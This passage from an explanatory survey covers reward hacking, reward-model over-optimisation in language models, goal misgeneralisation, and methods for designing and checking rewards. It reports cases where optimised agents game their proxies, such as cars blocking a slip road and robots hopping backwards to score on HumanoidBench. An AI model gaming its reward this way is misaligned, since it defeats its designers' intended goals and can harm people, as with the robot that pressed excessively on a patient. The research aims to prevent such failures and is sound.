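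This definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies for the goal. Maximising the opposite of the goal, for example, gives a bad result but is not reward hacking. A policy that falls short of the best possible result has also not hacked the reward if it does at least as well as the base policy.

In one example, a few self-driving cars on a simulated motorway can influence the traffic around them. The goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars drive like people, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. When they are optimised for average speed, they block the slip road. This raises the average speed because traffic on the motorway moves freely, but the cars behind the self-driving cars cannot join.

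People almost never stop on a slip road indefinitely, so the data from ordinary driving gave no information about what the proxy would be worth there. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend optimising the proxy while keeping the policy close to situations that the base policy reaches. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations, and r is the correlation under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1.44, the true gain is at least 0.35. If χ² is 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so the true return may have fallen.

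The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², so the formula guarantees an improvement only if the gain is more than √(1 − r²) times this maximum. This threshold is 60% of the maximum when r is 0.8 and 95% when r is 0.3, so the formula offers little assurance for a weak proxy.

The remedy compares how often the optimised policy and the base policy reach each situation, whereas the KL penalty that designers usually apply to language models compares their choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made almost the same choices as the base policy, but the small differences added up and the patient's blood glucose went far outside the healthy range.

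The chi-squared divergence also penalises unusual behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If a policy does something 1,000 times as often as the base policy, each occurrence counts as about 7 in the average that gives the KL divergence and 999 in the average that gives chi-squared. The researchers could not calculate the divergence directly, so they trained another network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the divergence from its output.

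They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true return of five training runs at the penalty strength that worked best for each method.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
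| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking. The new penalty prevented it in all five environments. In the traffic and insulin simulations, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but it achieved only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions.

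The comparison favours every penalty, because choosing the best strength required the true return, which a designer normally doesn't have. The "true" reward for the language model was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it because they had found that an optimiser could hack it too.

Requiring a policy to stay close to human behaviour suits some goals better than others. It can prevent strange failures, but the policy may miss good strategies that people never use.

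*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to show that, under its assumptions, a proxy reward can be corrected so that it no longer leads to a policy worse than the base policy.

### Over-optimisation of learned rewards

Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy keeps rising while the goal stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022, using language models from the GPT-3 series. Human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. Its score, called the gold reward, represented the goal. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers and used these models as proxies.

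The researchers then optimised the proxies by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it also predicted results for up to 60,000.

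Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that the errors depended on the goal, and that the most overrated answers were also worse than average. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell more slowly. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

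*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

More recent work concerns how far designers can safely optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement in the true reward that is roughly proportional to

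√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the designers allow. If K is much smaller than log M, the designers waste some of their data. If K is larger, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may do harm.

They tested the part about data with a gold reward model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward each proxy could achieve fitted the formula closely. More data helps only a little, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by about 40%. The experiment does not firmly establish the exact formula, because log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the ten tests.

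Collecting new judgements during training should help, because the proxy can learn about the unusual answers that optimisation produces. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), such updates made the proxy agree with an expert model's scores again. But when the proxy had learned only from the scores, the policy over-optimised it again within 200 training steps of each update. Proxies that also learned from the expert's written feedback were much more resistant to over-optimisation.

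Which outputs a proxy misjudges can matter more than the size of its errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in a model small enough to calculate exactly. The largest error is 0.9 for both, and the policy starts with a true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first, and the true reward rises to about 0.67 as optimisation increases, then falls to 0.40. The other overrates a bad output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start.

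Early stopping would help with the first proxy but not the second. Even an optimiser with a limited budget for changing the policy reduced the true reward to 0.04 under the second proxy. Keeping a policy close to its starting point protects against a proxy's errors about unfamiliar behaviour, but not against its errors about behaviour that is already common.

### When over-optimisation does little harm

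Over-optimisation doesn't always make results worse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, but the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. A designer who trusted the proxy would have overestimated a real improvement.

Majka and El-Mhamdi describe conditions for what they call benign Goodhart. The goal and the error must both be normally distributed, and the goal must vary more than the error. For a high threshold m, the expected goal of candidates with proxy scores above m is then approximately

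m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if better candidates tend to have lower errors. When a is larger than b, the fraction is always positive, so the goal keeps rising with the proxy.

If the error varies more than the goal, a strong negative covariance between the two can reverse this. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so the goal falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point on the proxy. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with the goal before optimisation, so checking ordinary candidates would reveal this. If the error is independent of the goal, c is 0 and the goal rises whatever the variances are. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the error varied about ten times as much as the goal.

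Even in the benign case, the proxy becomes less informative among the highest scorers. With an overall correlation of 0.3, the correlation among candidates with proxy scores above 3 is only about 0.08. Those candidates are still better than average, but their proxy scores hardly show which of them is best. A weak correlation among top scorers therefore does not prove that optimisation has done harm.

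Heavy-tailed errors can also be harmless if the goal has a heavier tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that optimisation remains useful in this case, because an extreme score is more likely to come from an exceptionally good candidate than from an exceptional error. This might apply to a search for inventions, if a few are worth far more than the rest and the judges' errors are modest.

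When the error has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy can lower the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the two can become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors. In one version, doubling the threshold on the proxy cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter.

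A designer can also avoid harm by limiting the agent's capabilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers objectives based on outcomes instead of actions. It proves that, under certain conditions, virtually any such objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, but that limiting the agent's capabilities to the right degree produces valuable outcomes.

These conditions are hard to check in advance, because how heavy a tail is depends on extreme candidates, and a designer can learn little about those from ordinary ones. To choose the best limit on optimisation, the designer also needs some way to measure the goal, at least occasionally, to find the point at which further optimisation starts to reduce it.

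### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward contains no error. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the designers' goal exactly.

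During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved it to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Unlike in reward hacking, the agent does badly on the reward as well as on the intended goal. In the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happened together, so pursuing either one earned the same reward. Running to the right may have been easier to learn.

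The same researchers found a similar problem in a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys, including those it had no use for.

More varied training fixed the problem in CoinRun. The more often the researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random only within the rightmost 20% of the level. This separated the coin from the end of the level enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere.

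Designers won't always know which two goals they need to separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests methods that automatically search for training levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level has high regret, so the program gives it more levels like that one.

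Choosing the levels with the lowest return would not work as well, because some levels offer little reward however well the agent plays, and the program might keep choosing those without ever exposing the agent's mistake. Regret avoids this problem because it is low whenever the agent does nearly as well as possible. But the program can choose only from the levels available to it, and if the coin is at the right-hand end of all of them, running there will produce no regret.

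## How to test a success measure before optimising it

A designer can find some faults in a measure before training by imagining two outcomes and working out which scores higher. In CoastRunners, for example, a designer who knew the point values might have worked out that circling in the lagoon scores higher than finishing the course, but only if they had thought of circling.

### Checking a reward on paper

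In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks of this kind and applied them to rewards from 19 papers on self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers closely. Only one fully described its reward, discount rate, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so they wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details.

One check is whether the measure ranks a car that stays parked above one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes, as almost everyone would. Knox and colleagues could estimate the returns in both cases for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

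They then calculated how many kilometres of driving per crash would make a reward score driving and staying parked equally:

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Here G is the undiscounted return and p is the share of trips that succeed. For each crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip before the crash, so

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of trip

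Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre, −100 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. On a 10-kilometre trip, arriving earns 10 points and crashing halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving is 95/105, which is 9.5 successful trips per crash, or one crash every 100 kilometres. A car that crashes every 110 kilometres therefore earns more by driving than by staying parked. The designer would have to raise the penalty to a million points to make the car stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per crash.

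Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with American crash statistics for drivers aged 16 and 17, and with a rough estimate for drunk drivers of the same age. None of the rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenagers'. The strictest would still favour driving even if it caused 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the estimate for drunk teenagers. One of the nine came from a paper about a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

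These figures describe the reward functions and don't show how the trained cars drove. The calculation also ignores the discounting of future rewards, which nearly all the papers used in training. A low collision penalty can be deliberate, because a high one may teach an unskilled driver not to move. Similarly, GT Sophy once pulled over to avoid collisions. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

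Another check is whether reward shaping could change the best policy. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Other checks are whether the reward omits an outcome, such as passengers' comfort, or counts one twice, for example by penalising both collisions and repair costs.

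After training, the designer checks for loopholes by taking a recorded drive that contains a bad habit, changing it just enough to remove the habit, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the habit.

### Turning the comparison into a score

A single comparison can show that a reward is bad, but not that it is good. Muslimani and colleagues therefore use a larger set of pairs, in which a person has chosen the better of two recorded attempts. The designer calculates which attempt in each pair has the higher return. If there are no ties, the trajectory alignment coefficient is

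(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

If a reward agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on 3, its score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. The calculation requires no training, so a designer can repeat it after every change to the reward.

In a study of this method, eleven practitioners adjusted eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All of them could see the returns for 15 pairs of attempts, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. Those six also reported less mental effort, although they still changed the weights 44 times on average.

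The groups were very small, and one of the paper's authors had chosen the better attempt in each pair. Even the better group's rewards did much worse than the game's standard reward, which led to a successful landing every time. A reward can rank 15 pairs correctly and still wrongly score behaviour that appears in none of them.

### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers train an agent, watch it and adjust the reward until they like the result. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues found that 22 of 24 experts had designed their latest reward this way. They then studied the consequences in a simple game.

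The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with the same learning algorithm at different settings, and ranked them at each setting by the agent's success during training. The rankings for discount rates of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. With one reward function, the agent spent about 94,000 steps not hungry at a discount rate of 0.8, but about 13,000 at 0.99.

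Changing the discount rate can also change which policy earns the most, so this comparison partly reflects a change in the objective. But changing only the learning rate, which controls how much each experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of just 0.11. A reward may therefore work well only with the settings its designer used.

The researchers also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together.

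One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The last state is clearly the best, but the best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. Staying there earns 0.3 per step, while an agent that leaves for the food may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 point per step until it gets back to the water. Most participants judged each state separately like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up.

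Booth and colleagues called a reward overfitted if its designer had tried and rejected another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. By this definition, 15 of the 22 people they could assess had overfitted their reward. The term is a little harsh, because participants were asked to find the best combination of reward and algorithm, not a reward that would work with any algorithm. But overfitting causes problems when someone reuses the reward or compares algorithms with it, since the comparison favours the algorithm the designer tuned the reward with.

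A designer can guard against this by testing the final reward with a second algorithm and on layouts not used in the tuning. Success in these tests has to be judged by a separate measure of the task, such as steps without hunger, but many social tasks have no such measure.

### Keeping objectives separate

A designer who adds several objectives together has to choose their weights before knowing what trade-offs are possible. Multi-objective selection postpones this choice. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The optimiser looks for a varied set of policies that no other policy dominates, called the Pareto front. The designer then chooses from them, as the committee did with GT Sophy.

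*Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* tests this in simulation, beginning with a version of Floreano and Mondada's maze. The single score was again the product of two factors, one for driving fast and straight and the other for keeping clear of walls. When the best robots met a wall, they turned quickly on the spot, always in the same direction. This avoided walls efficiently, but the robots got trapped in parts of the circuit and covered less than 20% of it.

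When the researchers treated the two factors as separate objectives, evolution also produced robots that followed a wall. These robots were slower but explored the maze well. The researchers found this by measuring how much of the maze each robot covered, which neither objective measured. Multi-objective selection produced better candidates, but the researchers still needed a measure closer to the goal to choose among them.

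Adding the two factors with different weights worked less well. With a weight of 0.2 on speed, the robots stayed away from walls without navigating, and with 0.6 they mostly drove fast without avoiding anything. In a second task, ten robots had to travel as a group. When distance and staying together had equal weights, the group tended to stay together without moving, whereas treating them as separate objectives produced reasonable flocking in every run.

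The third task had a severe bootstrap problem. Six robots had to switch off 18 lights, and each light went off only when three robots were beside it at once. When fitness counted only the lights switched off, most runs scored zero for many generations. Adding the number of lights each robot visited as a second objective produced good solutions in every run. Because visits were a separate objective, the designers did not have to decide how many were worth one light switched off.

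Pareto optimisation spreads the search over many trade-offs, so optimising a single score can be more efficient if the designer already has a good one. It also becomes less selective as objectives are added. Among 1,000 candidates with unrelated scores, about 7 are on the Pareto front with two objectives, 29 with three and 157 with five. If no objective measures honesty, for example, the front may not include an honest policy.

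### Searching for novelty

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, removes the objective from selection altogether. The designer chooses a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends its trial. The program keeps an archive of unusual behaviours and scores each new robot by

ρ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

where the d's are the distances from its behaviour to the k most similar ones in the archive and the current population. A robot that ends up somewhere new scores highly even if it is further from the goal. The program checks for the goal only to decide when to stop.

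Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with selecting robots for finishing close to the goal, using the same evolutionary algorithm in two mazes with dead ends that led towards the goal. In the easier maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting for closeness succeeded in three, no better than selecting robots at random, which succeeded in four.

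The result depended on the maze being enclosed. When the researchers removed two outer walls, a robot could always reach somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then succeeded in only five of 100 runs, and selection for closeness succeeded in two.

Novelty search avoids a misleading score, but the designer still has to choose which differences in behaviour count and be able to recognise success. Both are easy in a maze, but a program searching for new kinds of conversation could produce endless varieties of nonsense, and someone would have to judge which conversations had gone well. Novelty search also doesn't reward refining a solution, so it would not take the last tenths of a second off a lap time.

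### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer can also keep the written reward but have the agent treat it as evidence about the goal, not as its definition. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer has thought about grass and dirt paths but not lava. The robot is rewarded for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The reward includes no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight through.

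Their method assumes that the designer chose a reward that worked well in the training environment. The probability of writing the reward w̃ when the true reward is w is proportional to

exp(β × V)

where V is the true return, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The program reverses this with Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each possible true reward is.

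Training included no lava, so any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore gives no information about whether lava is good, bad or harmless. The robot then chooses the route with the best worst-case result across the plausible rewards.

Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 points, each step subtracts 1, and a square of lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10. A four-step route crosses two squares of lava, and an eight-step route avoids the lava.

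| Route | Written reward, lava worth 0 | Worst case, lava worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 6 | −14 |
| Round the lava | 2 | 2 |

A literal robot takes the first route and a cautious one takes the second. In simulated grid experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their method kept the robot out of lava much more reliably, even when its sensors had no category for lava. The method worked less well when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for a target.

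The method also handles two measures that agree in training but later stop agreeing, such as points and winning in a boat race. The designer could have meant either one, so the robot looks for behaviour that does well on both.

The same caution also makes the robot avoid a pot of gold that the designer didn't think of. Like a penalty for departing from a reference policy, it can rule out good new behaviour along with bad. The robot also has to know which environment the designer had in mind, and the true reward has to be among the possibilities it considers. Booth and colleagues' results support the basic assumption, since many experts wrote rewards that were right for easy layouts and wrong for harder ones.

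### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often say which of two attempts is better without being able to write a formula for it. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compares short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent tries to produce behaviour the person prefers while asking for as few comparisons as possible. The usual method trains a reward model by assuming that

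P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. If they are 3 and 2, the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices more likely.

Here the comparisons are used to create the reward instead of checking it, so a designer should keep some of them for testing. In one Gran Turismo 7 test, Muslimani and colleagues used 1,429 comparisons in which the faster lap always counted as better. The program had to learn how much weight to give progress along the track, while the other terms of the reward stayed fixed.

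| Method | Weight on progress | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 1.0 | 276.0 s |
| Usual way of learning from comparisons | 0.5 | 277.7 s |
| Their method | 7.0 | 270.7 s |

Every comparison favoured speed, but the usual method learned a weight that made the cars slightly slower than the standard reward did. Some comparisons didn't fit the simple reward model, and the usual method gives those a lot of influence. The new method limits how much any one comparison can count. From the same data, the two methods learned weights that differed by a factor of 14.

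Agents trained on a learned reward can also perform much worse than agents trained on the true one. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on rewards learned from people's ratings averaged returns of about 1,000 with either method, compared with about 2,500 for agents trained on the true reward.

### Language models that write rewards

Eureka, a system from 2023, automated trial and error in reward design. GPT-4 read a description of the task and the simulator's source code and wrote several reward functions. The system trained a policy with each, kept the reward whose policy performed best, and gave GPT-4 statistics on how each term had changed during training so it could write a better version. The *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on most tasks and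 taught a simulated hand to spin a pen, but that the system required an extremely large amount of computation.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of this process on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed a check for code errors. The best resulting policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded.

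Some of the failures are reward hacking, where the agent scores highly without succeeding at the task. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports that this happened with 10.4% of Eureka's rewards over 20 tasks for a robot hand. Another 21.2% gave no useful learning signal. The figures for URDP, a later system, were 4.7% and 12.6%.

Eureka could discard these rewards because it already had a measure of success, such as whether the button was down. This means less work for the designer, since success at the end of a task is often much easier to define than a reward for every step. But Eureka relies entirely on that measure to choose among rewards. It helps with the bootstrap problem, while the designer still has to define the goal.

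Newer systems search more widely or try to avoid wasted training. *RF-Agent* (2026) explores a tree of possible rewards, using the results of earlier attempts, but still has to train many policies. CARD first checks whether a new reward ranks successful attempts above failed ones, much as Knox and colleagues recommend. Ma and colleagues used the trajectory alignment coefficient to discard candidate rewards for Gran Turismo automatically, with judgements from another AI model instead of a person.

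Ma and colleagues' system did not need a measure of success, and neither does RDA. In RDA, a model that can interpret images uses frames from an attempt to rate how well the robot completed the task, so the designer depends on the model's ratings instead.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six existing methods with the same amount of training. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and selects them by the benchmark's score, did best overall. The researchers also tested 30 design choices separately and found that only four clearly helped. They combined several simple choices into a new method, ERA-U, which uses an image-reading judge and never receives the benchmark's score. ERA-U outperformed every existing method except REvolve.

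The benchmark's score still influenced ERA-U, because the researchers had used it on four tasks to choose among 24 versions of the method. ERA-U kept its advantage when they excluded those tasks, so it had not simply adapted to them, but they had still used the score to judge which version was better.

Two of the researchers also watched recordings of the trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so in a natural way. The table shows how closely their ratings followed the benchmarks' scores.

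| Benchmark | Correlation for completion | Correlation for naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 | Not rated |
| Assistax (care for a patient) | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid robot) | 0.26 | Nearly all ratings at the minimum |

On HumanoidBench, nine of 67 policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs that scored about as well, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's human-written reward, and a language model that wrote better rewards would only have exploited that fault more effectively.

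The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only two raters, both of them authors. Some of the low ones may also reflect the difficulty of judging from video rather than a fault in the benchmark. It is hard to judge a robot's speed when its gait is strange, or the force of its hand on a patient's skin. But an image-reading model works from the same video and probably has the same difficulty. In some recordings, the camera angle hid the result of the task. The model rated them anyway, and the researchers noticed the problem only when they watched the recordings themselves.

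In one Assistax task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object and enough to cause severe pain. The robot scored poorly on a second measure in the benchmark, which represents the patient's preferences. The researchers recommend giving judges readings such as speed when a video doesn't show what matters. Including force among those readings would have revealed the problem with this robot.
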